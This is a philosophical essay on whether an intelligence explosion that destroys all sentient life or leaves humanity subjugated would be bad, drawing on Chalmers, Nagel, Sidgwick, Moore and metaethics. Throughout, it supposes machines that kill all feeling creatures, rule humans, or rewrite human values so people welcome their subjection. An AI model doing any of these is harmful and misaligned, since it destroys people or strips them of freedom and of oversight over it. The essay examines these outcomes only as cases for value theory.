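# Would It Be Bad if Machines Destroyed All Sentient Life or Subjugated Humanity? Subjective and Objective Badness

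## Chalmers's claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines do the same, and so on until their abilities far exceed those of any human mind. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the idea before David Chalmers (2010) laid out the argument for it premise by premise in *The Singularity*. Most of his paper is about whether an explosion will happen and whether a person could survive as a copy of their brain running on a computer. Between those topics, he briefly discusses the ethical question of whether the resulting world would be good.

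Chalmers begins by distinguishing subjective value from objective value. An outcome's subjective value, which he also calls agent-relative, is how good it is for a particular person and the people that person cares about. Its objective, or agent-neutral, value is how good it is, judged impartially, that such a world exists. He links subjective value mainly to self-interest and objective value mainly to morality. The same event can be good in one sense and bad in the other. If a firm turns down your sister and hires a better-qualified stranger, the result is subjectively bad for you but may be objectively fine.

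Chalmers then declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, either subjectively or objectively. He assumes only that it could have good and bad aspects. He counts an end to disease and poverty as good. He writes that the destruction of all sentient life "would be bad", and that machines subjugating humans "would be at least subjectively bad". He finds other cases harder, including human immortality, the loss of old traditions, and the replacement of all humans by nonhuman systems. He thinks replacement would plausibly be subjectively bad but could arguably be objectively good, at least for someone who holds that the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He remains "uncertain about both facts and values", since we do not know what the world after an explosion would be like, and even if we did, we would still have to work out its value.

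Chalmers states his verdict on destruction without qualification, hedges his verdict on subjugation, and splits his verdict on replacement into a probable "bad" and a possible "good". He gives no argument for the verdicts on destruction and subjugation, and he doesn't return to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to the 26 commentaries on the paper. He concedes there that the consequences of an intelligence explosion were among the areas in which his article "had the least to say".

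Chalmers's judgments of the three outcomes don't depend only on how many people die. Destruction and replacement both leave no humans, yet he calls destruction simply "bad" and allows that replacement might be good. Subjugation need not kill anyone, and he mentions no case for its being objectively good. It is also odd that he condemns destruction without qualification, because subjective value is value for somebody, and destruction is the only one of the three outcomes that might leave nobody for anything to be bad for.

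Chalmers's phrase "at least subjectively bad" leaves open whether subjugation would be objectively bad too. He calls the destruction of all sentient life simply "bad" without saying which kind of badness he means. Presumably he means both, since he has just distinguished the two.

Chalmers shows the same caution elsewhere in the paper. He writes that a powerful machine with the wrong values would bring "disaster (relative to our values)". When he compares copying and enhancing human minds with creating an objectively better species, he thinks human self-interest favours the human minds but the moral calculation could go either way. He says extinction is plainly undesirable "from a self-interested standpoint". Except when he discusses the destruction of all sentient life, he is consistently readier to say what would be bad for humans than what would be objectively bad.

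### The three outcomes

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Destroying all sentient life therefore means leaving no people or dogs, and no fish or machines if they can feel. The word "life" is slightly misleading, because a sentient computer would not be alive in the biological sense. Chalmers clearly counts such minds, since he argues that nonbiological systems can be conscious and says that switching off a simulation with conscious AIs in it would be a form of genocide. So a sentient machine that killed every human and animal would have committed an atrocity, but it would not have destroyed all sentient life, because the machine itself would remain.

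Replacement means that humans cease to exist and machine minds take their place. Animals may or may not survive. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Replacement is terminal but not final. Destruction of all sentient life goes further than final extinction, which could leave birds and other animals alive.

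Any judgement on whether machines should replace humanity depends on whether the machines can feel. Suppose they are brilliant and feel nothing. This is coherent on Chalmers's terms, because for his main argument he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. If the animals are gone too, the same event is both replacement and the destruction of all sentient life, and his two verdicts on it seem to conflict. The case he mentions for replacement rests on intelligence and complexity, which these machines would have. But he also writes that a copy of a person that lacked consciousness would have a life of greatly diminished meaning and value.

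Subjugation leaves humans alive but under the lasting control of machines that they cannot remove or contest. It need not involve cruelty. Subjugated people might be comfortable, healthy and rarely interfered with, but they would still live under what political philosophers call domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used. Subjugation also differs from inferiority, which Chalmers lists with extinction, isolation and integration as one of four possible outcomes for humans after an intelligence explosion. He worries that inferiority would drain our lives of significance. But someone can be inferior without being controlled, as an amateur is in a chess club full of grandmasters.

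Destruction and replacement both involve human extinction, which includes both going extinct, the process of dying out, and being extinct, the state that follows. The process can be a massacre, or a last generation can choose to have no children and die naturally. "Destroying" suggests a massacre, while "replacement" suggests something more like a peaceful handover. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between Chalmers's two verdicts. A fair comparison would keep the manner of extinction the same and vary only what comes afterwards.

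### What "bad" claims

"Bad" applies to outcomes and "wrong" applies to acts. For example, a storm that drowns a fishing crew is bad, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, divides ethical theory in the same way. The theory of the right covers acts such as keeping promises and telling lies, while the theory of value covers states such as pleasure and pain, which are not actions and so cannot be right or wrong.

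The two kinds of judgement can also conflict. Other things equal, a world with one murder is better than a world with two. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) points out, most people find it natural to think that you ought not to commit a murder even to prevent two others. This intuition is a problem for classical consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Chalmers's verdicts concern outcomes, so they would stand even if the machine that did the killing understood nothing. They do not settle whether the people who built it acted wrongly.

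Something can also be bad in one respect and good overall. Having a tooth filled hurts, but it is still worth doing. The end of all sentient life would end all pain, and even someone horrified by the prospect can grant that this is a good thing about it. The dispute is over whether it would be bad overall. Chalmers presents his list as one of good and bad aspects, so a strict reader could take "would be bad" to mean only that destruction would count against any explosion that included it. That reading is hard to defend for destruction, which would leave nobody to enjoy any later benefits. It remains plausible for subjugation, because machines that ruled humans might also cure their diseases.

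The remaining distinction is between "good" and "better". A night on an airport bench is better than a night in the rain, but it is not a good night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one natural view, on which "good" works like "tall". A tall person is taller than some standard supplied by the context, and a good thing is better than some such standard. Many moral philosophers disagree and think that a complete list of what is better than what would still not settle which things are good. Either way, when someone says "destruction would be bad", it makes sense to ask "compared with what?" An empty world might be worse than the present one but better than a future of unending torture. Someone could also think an empty world better than the present one without thinking it good.

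Much of the theory about extinction takes this comparative form. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. A world with nobody in it contains no welfare, so destruction is worse on this view only if the lives it prevents or cuts short would have contained more good than bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, so the focus is on the people the catastrophe kills rather than those who would have come after them.

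### Three senses of "subjective"

Philosophers call value "subjective" in at least three senses, and Chalmers's hedge means something different in each. Agent-relative badness is badness from the standpoint of a particular agent and those the agent cares about, regardless of how it looks from other standpoints. Badness only for someone consists entirely in some individual's life or situation getting worse. Mind-dependent badness exists only because someone has, or would have, certain attitudes.

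Chalmers's labels belong to the agent-relative sense, and they have a history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel used "subjective" and "objective" for two kinds of reason in 1970, Derek Parfit introduced "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984, and Nagel then adopted Parfit's terms. The entry's illustration is a phone call. Suppose that you have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. Two general principles could lie behind that reason:

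- For every person p and act A, if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- For every person p and act A, if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

If the principle about "someone" is right, your reason to call her is agent-neutral. It doesn't depend on her being your friend, and you have equal reason to call a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. If the principle about "p's friend" is right, the reason is agent-relative. The formal mark of this is that the condition refers back to p, the person who has the reason. Chalmers extends the distinction from reasons to whole outcomes.

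Something can be bad relative to someone without being bad for them, although the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains subjective or agent-relative goods as things that are good for someone in particular. Chalmers also seems to equate the two when he writes of how good a world would be "for me". In an example from the Stanford entry on value, a murder by Franz may be worse relative to Franz than a murder by Jens, because Franz has a special responsibility for what he himself does. That could be so even if Franz's murder made him rich and Jens's did Franz no good. Whether agent-relative value of this stronger kind exists is controversial, and Mark Schroeder has disputed that anyone has defined it without presupposing a particular theory. Chalmers's claim about subjugation does not require it, only that things would go badly for humans.

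Objective badness is distinct from badness simpliciter. Some philosophers believe that an outcome can be bad simpliciter, meaning bad without being bad for anyone in particular. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard deny the corresponding claim about goodness, arguing that nothing can be good without being good for someone. Chalmers's division does not require taking a side. A neutral observer might deplore an outcome purely because of what it does to the individuals in it, and that would be a judgement of agent-neutral value even if nothing is bad simpliciter.

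Mind-dependence concerns what makes a value judgement true, whereas agent-relativity concerns whose standpoint the judgement takes. An ethical egoist holds the agent-relative principle that each person has reason to pursue their own welfare, but may also hold that this is true whatever anybody thinks of it. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral because it counts everyone's welfare equally, yet a utilitarian may believe that the principle holds only because human beings, on reflection, approve of it. So "subjectively bad", as Chalmers uses it, does not mean "bad in somebody's opinion".

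Chalmers raises a case that shows the difference. Designers build a machine to ensure that human values are fulfilled, and the machine does so by changing the values. Suppose it makes people like being ruled. If the badness of their subjugation depended only on the attitudes of those living under it, the machine would have removed the badness by changing those attitudes. But if the badness lies in how their lives go, they may be as badly off as before and merely unable to mind. Chalmers treats this outcome as one to avoid. That would be strange when everyone's attitudes are satisfied, unless someone's present attitudes, or something other than attitudes, still mattered.

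## From bad for us to bad from a neutral standpoint

If machines subjugated humanity, every human would have a reason to regret it. That alone would not make the outcome bad from a neutral standpoint. When a firm collapses, every shareholder regrets it for their own sake, but its competitors may be delighted. Perhaps humans would also be objecting only for their own sake, even though there are more of them.

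One way to find out whether the outcome is bad in the agent-neutral sense is to imagine an observer with nothing at stake, such as an alien astronomer who learns what happened from far away. The alien has a reason to wish it had not happened if it is bad in that sense, but not if it is bad only relative to humans, even though the alien can understand why humans minded.

### Why a stranger's pain would count

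The classic argument that the alien has a reason comes from Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published 1874). Sidgwick begins with prudence. A sensible person does not prefer a small pleasure today to a larger one next year merely because it comes sooner, since both are parts of one life. He then treats different people's lives in the same way, as parts of a larger whole, the universal good. One individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another from "the point of view of the universe", that is, judged without favouring any place in it. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not only at the part in their own life. So I ought to give your good as much weight as mine, except where I know less about it or am less able to bring it about.

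Sidgwick counts every being capable of pleasure and pain, as he says Bentham and Mill did, and he thinks it arbitrary to stop at humans. So on his view, an outcome could be bad for every human without being bad overall. If pigs and chickens benefited from human subjugation, their gains would count too.

The argument also has a gap, which Sidgwick saw. An egoist who says only "my happiness is good for me, so I pursue it" has made no claim about what is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick's argument works against the egoist only if he adds that his happiness is good, and not just good for him, because he then has to explain why someone else's equal happiness is less good. A careful egoist won't add that. Sidgwick never found a satisfactory proof that putting oneself first is irrational, and he regarded this as the deepest problem in ethics.

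Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, tries to close the gap by starting from physical pain. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone in severe pain has a reason to want it to stop, and an onlooker can recognise that reason. It would be bizarre to look at a person with a hand on a hot stove and deny that they had any reason to move it.
2. Reasons are general. If something gives one person a reason, it gives the same kind of reason to anyone in a comparable position.
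3. The general reason could take either of two forms. Perhaps each person has reason to want their own pain to stop. Or perhaps everyone has reason to want any pain to stop, no matter whose it is.
4. What the sufferer objects to is what the pain is like. The thought that the pain is *mine* plays no part in seeing that it is bad.
5. An onlooker who adopts the sufferer's attitude therefore adopts an objection to the pain itself: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."
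6. So everyone has a reason to want any pain to stop, and pain is bad from a neutral standpoint.

An egoist can accept that reasons are general, since egoism is itself a general principle. The dispute is over whether a reason to relieve pain depends on whose pain it is. Nagel thinks it doesn't. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why the groans from the next bed should make him want one for his neighbour. Nagel finds the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful and its awfulness is the reason. He also thinks egoists end up with an odd pair of beliefs, that they have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache but that there is no reason for them to have one.

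Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel's conclusion does not follow from the pains being equally awful. Two mortgages can be equally large without giving me any reason to pay yours. Likewise, the pains in the two beds can be equally awful even if each is awful only for the person who has it. Carlson is right, so Nagel needs the claim about what sufferers object to, which is also open to doubt. Someone who ducks a falling branch doesn't think "this is *my* head", but that may still be their reason for ducking. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, condemns egoism but considers it very hard to refute.

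Nagel does not claim to have a proof. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Nagel agrees that a person with this preference is not being inconsistent, but he thinks them unreasonable. He would put the burden of proof on anyone who says that pain is bad only for whoever feels it, which seems fair. His argument will not persuade a determined egoist, but it does show that the egoist has to accept that the alien could watch billions of people burn and have no reason even to wish the burning would stop.

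Korsgaard denies that value must belong either to one person or to the universe. She thinks values are intersubjective, meaning that reasons hold between people who can make claims on one another. A neighbour's groans give me a reason because he and I can address each other, and no further fact about the universe is needed. On this account it is less clear what the alien has reason to want, because the alien and the victims will never be able to ask anything of each other.

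### Aims that remain personal

Even if pain gives everyone a reason, many of the things people want for themselves may not. Suppose someone badly wants to learn all of Beethoven's piano sonatas by heart. Nagel grants that she has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as her reason to get rid of a headache, but he denies that strangers have a comparable reason to want her to succeed. They can see why the project matters to her even if it doesn't matter to them. He calls reasons like hers reasons of autonomy.

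MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a set of teaching notes on Nagel, lists three marks of such reasons. They come from things a person values by choice, they generally don't come from values everyone shares, and they don't concern what a life is like from the inside. The reason to relieve the pain of a burn has none of these marks. People don't choose to want the pain gone, anyone would want it gone, and it fills the sufferer's experience.

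Nagel still gives ambitions some neutral importance. Success is usually pleasant and failure usually hurts, and everyone has some reason to care about those feelings. He also gives neutral value to goods that people need whatever their aims, including health, food, freedom, self-respect and access to opportunities. The alien therefore has a reason to want the pianist to be free to practise, but no reason to want her to master the *Hammerklavier*.

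It is not obvious that Nagel has drawn the line in the right place. Everybody seems to value getting what they want, and nobody exactly chooses to value it. The MIT notes raise this difficulty and suggest that Nagel may have no independent argument against giving neutral weight to getting what one wants. The pleasure of success is a poor substitute, because the pianist wants to play the sonatas, not to feel as though she had. Hill (2012), in *Pains and projects*, finds the contrast between pains and projects intuitively plausible in Nagel's examples, but those examples compare a serious pain with a fairly dispensable hobby. Suppose instead that a scholar spends forty years on a dictionary and dies just before a fire destroys the only manuscript, so she feels no distress. On Nagel's account, a stranger has more reason to regret somebody's stubbed toe than the failure of her project, which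 many people would find hard to accept.

Chalmers says that subjugation would be "at least subjectively bad". Nagel's list of general goods includes freedom. If Nagel is right, machines that took away people's freedom would be taking something everyone has a reason to want people to have, even if the machines kept them comfortable. Subjugation would then be objectively bad in at least one respect, and Chalmers could have hedged less. Whether it would be bad overall depends on what else the outcome contains.

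### Adding up what happens to different people

Sidgwick's comparison between the parts of a life and the people in the universe has a weak point. If I go to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, I both suffer the drill and get the benefit, but if you suffer so that I can benefit, nobody gets both. John Rawls complained in 1971 that utilitarians ignore this difference between persons. John Taurek pressed the point in 1977 by arguing that many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Someone who agrees with Taurek can still accept that each person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it stopped, while rejecting the idea that there is also a total pain, felt by no one, that is worse than any individual's.

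The natural reply is that numbers can matter even if nobody feels the total. A rescuer who can save either one person from a burning house or five from the house next door can see that more people need help there, without imagining the five as one giant victim. But this shows at most that more people can make for a stronger reason. It doesn't show how to weigh many small benefits against a few terrible losses, which is where the objection is strongest.

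The objection is weaker than it first seems when applied to the destruction of all sentient life. If the outcome is worse for each individual and better for none, we can call it worse without adding up gains and losses. We need to add them up only when some individuals gain and others lose, or when we want to count lives that will never begin. Subjugation might well have winners. If the ruling machines are sentient and flourishing, a utilitarian could argue that their gains outweigh what humans lose. Someone who rejects sums can reject this argument, but they can't use a sum to argue that the human losses are greater. They would need another reason to side with the humans, such as a right not to be ruled.

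### Whether an event can simply be bad

Some philosophers think the search for neutral badness rests on a misuse of words. In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach (1956) distinguishes two kinds of adjective, which he calls predicative and attributive. "Red" is predicative. A red car is a car and is red, and two observers could establish those facts separately. One could see the colour from a distance, while a colour-blind friend with better eyesight could see that it is a car. "Big" is attributive. If a big flea were simply a flea and big, it would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. Nobody could find out that something is a good car by learning from one friend that it is good and from another that it is a car. On his view, something can be good or bad only as a thing of some kind.

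Geach concludes that we cannot sensibly call an event good or bad, because the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped as a god. Geach says it "would be senseless" to ask whether it was a good or bad event. On this view, "destroying all sentient life would be bad" is incomplete, at least until we take it as a judgement about what happens to living things or about what somebody does.

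Philippa Foot had a related worry about utilitarians who tell us to bring about the best state of affairs. She told Alex Voorhoeve, in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), that she could never get a firm grasp of that notion or of "good" in the abstract, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. In Voorhoeve's summary, she returns "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, which is to describe the kinds of things a benevolent person should want. If a lifeboat reaches a sinking trawler in time, we call this a good thing, meaning something like what a kind person would have hoped for. Foot can therefore say that the agonising death of every creature would be bad, but she does not accept that there is a standpoint outside the virtues from which somebody could rank whole worlds and then tell us to produce the best one.

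According to the publisher's summary of *Goodness and Advice*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) holds that no act is simply good, though it can be good in some way, such as good for Smith or good for Jones. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on goodness*, gives being good at football or baking as other examples.

If Thomson is right, the destruction of all sentient life may still be bad for every person and animal that dies. But once they are all dead, there is nobody left for the continuing absence of sentient life to be bad for, and no activity that it could be bad at. So the process of going extinct could be very bad on her view, but it is hard to see how the state that follows could be bad at all.

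The argument from grammar is vulnerable. A nuclear missile might be excellent as a missile, because it is accurate and reliable, and a person could still think it bad that it exists. That person is not judging it as a missile, so "bad" seems to have a use that does not depend on the noun. Geach could answer that some other noun is implied, but he would then have to say which one and why it must always be there. He also remarks in a footnote that we should expect a good Creator to make "a good world". Chalmers explains objective value as how good it is that a certain kind of world comes to exist, so if "world" will do as the noun, Geach's rule allows Chalmers to speak of a bad world. But we know what makes a knife good because we know what knives are for, and it is far from clear that worlds are for anything.

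In *Simply Good*, Miles Tucker defends G. E. Moore, Thomson's main target. Tucker agrees with her that a completely generic goodness makes no sense, but argues that Moore's theory was never about that kind of goodness. Siding with Foot also raises the awkward question of whether a benevolent person wants the trawler's crew to live because their drowning would be bad, or whether it would be bad because a benevolent person wants them to live. It is more natural to think that kind people are responding to something about drowning.

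We can also make the neutral claim without the disputed adjective "bad". Nagel writes in *Mind and Cosmos* that values are "not extra properties" but truths, such as that if what I do will make another creature suffer, this counts against doing it. We can restate "the destruction of all sentient life would be objectively bad" as "everyone, including the alien, has a reason to want it not to happen". Geach's remarks about fleas and cars don't apply to this sentence. He would probably still reject it, because he thinks the only relevant answer to "why should I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. But that would be a disagreement with Nagel about reasons, which the grammar of "good" will not settle.

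### A beautiful world that nobody sees

The neutral reasons so far have all concerned sentient beings, usually ones in pain. If all sentient life were destroyed, no one would be left, so the resulting world could be good or bad in itself only if things have value apart from anyone's experience of them.

Sidgwick wrote that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He also argued that, on reflection, a mind's relations to things outside it are not ultimately good apart from the consciousness that accompanies them. Moore disagreed in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a single heap of filth without one redeeming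 feature. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing else of value, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

He concedes that in practice there are always better things to pursue than unseen beauty, and that his beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy the view. He needs only the claim that beauty adds some value by itself. If it does, not all value depends on human existence.

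The usual reply is that the thought experiment is unfair. We can't picture an unseen sunset without in a sense looking at it, so our preference may just be about which scene we would rather look at. Moore can reply that we are able to judge things we would never witness, as when I prefer that my great-grandchildren be happy. But in that case there is somebody for whom things go well. Moore later gave up the view, and in his *Ethics* of 1912 he wrote that anything good in itself seems to involve consciousness. Nagel is unsure whether anything has value independently of all interests, though he is drawn to the idea in the case of beauty.

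Moore also excluded only human observers, so his description allows for a world full of contented seals. To apply his argument to a world with no sentient beings, we have to exclude the seals too. If the argument still works, then the condition in which the machines left the Earth would matter from a neutral standpoint. An Earth with forests and coral reefs but no creature able to feel would be better than one the machines had ground into rubble.

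This is a strange sort of support for Chalmers's verdict. Moore's argument gives an empty world a way of being good, and a sufficiently lovely one might contain a fair amount of value. If Sidgwick is right instead, an empty world contains nothing good and nothing bad. It could still be worse than a world of happy creatures, because it lacks what they have. But it would not be bad in the way that a world of suffering is bad, with something terrible going on in it. (Whether any of these judgements could be true if no mind were ever there to make them is a different question, about mind-dependence.)

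### A pain, an ambition and a people

Three cases show what the alien astronomer would have reason to care about. Ana has a kidney stone. Ben wants to swim the English Channel. Four thousand islanders speak a language found nowhere else, and they want a people like theirs to still exist in two hundred years.

Ana's case is the easiest. On Nagel's argument, everyone has a reason to want her pain to stop, including the alien. That reason doesn't depend on her being human, and a dog with the same stone and pain would give the alien an equally strong one. Only someone who sides with the egoist against Nagel can deny this.

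Ben has a good reason to train. The alien has a reason to want him to be free to try, and to hope that he doesn't drown or end up miserable. But according to Nagel, it has no reason to want a man to have swum from Dover to Calais. If Ben lost all interest in the swim and felt no regret, nothing of neutral importance would be missing. If satisfying a desire matters in its own right, the alien has a little more reason to want Ben to succeed while he still wants to do it.

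The islanders' wish is harder to place, because Nagel's marks give conflicting results. Nobody chooses to be born into a people, and many islanders have cared about their people's future for as long as they can remember. In this respect the wish is more like Ana's than Ben's. But an islander can move away and let the wish go, and what happens in two hundred years won't affect what anyone's life is like today. The general form of the reason also seems to be agent-relative: for every person p, p has reason to want p's own people to survive, so each people that has such a wish wants something different.

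We can see which parts of the islanders' loss are bad from a neutral standpoint by varying how their people comes to an end. If soldiers drive them off the island, there is fear, grief and loss of freedom, and everyone has a reason to object. If instead the young people marry mainlanders, move away happily and forget the language, and their grandparents never find out, the alien has very little to regret, unless the language was valuable in itself, as Moore thought beautiful scenery was. It may have been, but someone who believes this needs an argument about languages, because the islanders' attachment to theirs is not enough to show it.

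The same applies to humanity as a whole, but it is much harder to notice because everyone who has written about human extinction is human. An agent-relative reason that all of them share will look neutral, even though the alien lacks it. If humans died out painlessly and without coercion, our wish to continue would not by itself give the alien a reason to mind, although it might make the event terrible for us. (Whether we are entitled to favour our own species anyway is a further question.) If machines killed us in agony, the alien would have the same kind of reason to mind as it has with Ana, for each of several billion people.

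## Whether the badness depends on anyone's attitudes

Even on most theories that make badness depend on minds, an outcome can be bad when nobody is left to disapprove of it. Suppose machines that feel nothing have killed every creature that could feel. Someone might say that nothing bad remains because nobody is left to care. They could mean that nobody is worse off in an empty world, which is a point about harm to individuals. They could also mean that things are bad only where somebody disapproves of them, which is a claim about mind-dependence.

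### A world with no judge in it

A fifty-pound note is worth fifty pounds because people will accept it as payment, so it would be worthless in a world without people. Colour may work differently. Some philosophers think that being red is a matter of looking red to normal people in good light. If they are right, redness depends on us, but a tomato on a planet without people could still be red, because it is the kind of thing that looks red to us.

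The empty world raises two questions. One is whether a world must contain a judge before anything in it can be bad. The other is whether the judgement that it is bad depends on the attitudes of the people making it now. Someone who says there would be nobody left to mind is assuming that badness, like the value of money, exists only while there is someone to judge it. That is an odd assumption, because a woman who learns that everyone on Earth will die the week after she does would not normally be comforted by the thought that nobody would then be around to regret it.

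The philosopher Todd May considers this objection in *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, a New York Times essay reprinted by Gulf News. He is writing about the end of humans, not of all sentient life, and he thinks it would be a loss because humans bring art, science and a kind of wonder that most other animals lack. His imagined critic says this would be a loss only from a human viewpoint, which would vanish along with us. May agrees, but he points out that the whole discussion takes place from a human viewpoint, since we are the ones asking and philosophy is something humans do. We don't have to judge the empty planet from the planet's own point of view, which doesn't exist.

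May's reply also works for the destruction of all sentient life. It depends on who is judging now, so it makes no difference whether any dogs or whales survive. (May himself suspects that human extinction might be a good thing overall, because of what we do to animals.)

His reply leaves open whether the judgement rests on our attitudes, though, and he goes further than he needs to when he says that the question requires a normative framework "restricted to human beings". We also do astronomy with human minds and human mathematics, and it doesn't follow that the stars depend on us. Similarly, we can judge badness only from a human standpoint, but the badness itself may or may not depend on us.

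### What the sentence could mean

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they say "destroying all sentient life would be bad". A good way to compare their theories is to suppose that everyone comes to approve of the destruction, perhaps because a machine alters their values before killing them.

Realists think the sentence describes the event and is true if the event would really be bad. Street (2006), who opposes realism, defines it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. She notes that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace, so the truth about him does depend on his attitudes. But realists believe that, given what he did value, no opinion of his or ours could make him any less depraved. Similarly,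 whether the destruction would be bad may depend on whether creatures are terrified by it, but not on whether anyone judges it to be bad, so everyone's approval would not make it any less bad.

Derek Parfit defended a strong form of realism in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that there are irreducibly normative truths, which we cannot restate in terms of physics or psychology. One of them is that we have a reason to want to avoid future agony. He thought that these truths, like those of arithmetic, don't need to be located anywhere in the universe. Other realists are naturalists, who think that badness is identical with some natural property, as water is identical with H2O. For instance, a naturalist who identified badness with loss of welfare would need to find out how much welfare was lost to know how bad the destruction was.

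J. L. Mackie agreed with the realists about what sentences like "destroying all sentient life would be bad" mean, but thought them all false. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he argued that ordinary moral talk claims to describe objective values, which would give people reasons to act whatever they happened to want. He thought such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe and that we would need some unexplained faculty to detect them, so he concluded that there are none. On this view, called error theory, the sentence is false in the way that "my neighbour is a witch" is false, because the speaker sincerely attributes a property that nothing has. It would be false whether or not everyone approved of the destruction. The claim that the destruction would be *good* would be false for the same reason.

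Expressivists think that someone who says it would be bad if machines destroyed all sentient life is expressing an attitude, such as opposition, and not describing anything. In its crude form, this view seems to imply that what they say is neither true nor false. It also has trouble with sentences like "if destroying all sentient life would be bad, then helping to do it would be bad". Someone can say this while undecided about the destruction, so they can't be expressing opposition to it. Geach raised this problem in the 1960s, and expressivists have been working on it ever since.

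With quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show that an expressivist can still talk like a realist. On his account, to call a moral judgement true is roughly to endorse it, so he can say that it is true that the destruction would be bad, and that it would be bad even if everyone approved. He treats "It would be fine if everyone approved" as a nasty moral opinion rather than a theory about the nature of value, because anyone who held it would oppose killing only while killing was unpopular. Blackburn says that the dog's pain, not our disapproval, makes it wrong to kick a dog, and the same goes for killing every dog. He sounds very much like Parfit, but Parfit thinks that our opposition is correct only if it matches a truth about badness, while Blackburn starts from the opposition and uses it to explain talk of such truths.

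Constructivists also give attitudes a central role, but they allow that attitudes can be mistaken. On a version that Street describes, whether a person has a reason to do something depends on whether they would judge that they had one in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another and against the facts. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. A man who is content to see every animal die because he believes that animals feel nothing may have a reason to object that he hasn't noticed. Mass approval would also be a mistake if it would not survive such reflection. But if the machine had altered people so thoroughly that reflection only strengthened their approval, they would have no reason to object. We would still have one, because our reasons come from our own values. Kantian constructivists, including Korsgaard,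 hope to show that even the altered people would have a reason to object, because anyone who reasons at all is committed to valuing other reasoning beings. In later work, Street denies that this can be shown.

Relativists think that "it would be bad" needs a standard to complete it, much as "it's midnight" needs a time zone. Gilbert Harman is the best-known defender of this kind of view. By our standards, the destruction would be bad. If everyone came to approve of it, they could truthfully say "it would be good", meaning good by their standards, but what we say now would still be true. Similarly, a person in Sydney who says it is midnight doesn't contradict a person in London who says it is afternoon. The problem for relativism is that we do seem to contradict the people who approve.

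None of these theories supports the claim that nothing bad would remain with nobody left to mind. Error theorists think the destruction would never have been bad, and the other theories allow us to call the empty world bad from our present standpoint. The claim needs a theory on which an outcome is bad only while someone disapproves of it, which would imply that a massacre stops being bad once the last witness has forgotten it.

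### Street's evolutionary argument

Street thinks that realism conflicts with what we know about our origins. Natural selection, she argues, has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they have some reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have endangered themselves and their young. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of the same tendencies. In Street's account, selection shaped basic inclinations, such as a pull towards feeding one's offspring, rather than moral opinions directly. These inclinations then shaped the opinions people formed once they could reflect. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might have thought our own survival good only so far as it was useful to the colony.

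Realists have to explain how this history relates to the truths about value they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then forming our values has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have arrived only by an extraordinary fluke, and most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong. A realist may reply that we have since corrected our values by thinking carefully. Street answers that we can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements, and that selection has distorted all of them.

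Realists might instead say that there is a relation, most obviously that our ancestors did better because they could recognise what was good. Parfit thought that we might have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account, and she treats it as a scientific hypothesis to be judged against others. Her own hypothesis is that evaluative judgements do the same job as reflexes, which link a circumstance to a useful response. A person's hand jerks back from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap shuts on an insect. Judging that you should help those who have helped you works in the same way, and it would have been just as useful to our ancestors if it had been false. Street thinks this hypothesis is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and better explains why we value the particular things we do.

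She also considers the idea that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. She replies that highly specialised abilities don't arise by accident, and that nobody thinks the human eye is a side effect of something unrelated. And if our grasp of value grew out of a simpler ability to detect value, realists would have to explain how we got the simpler ability.

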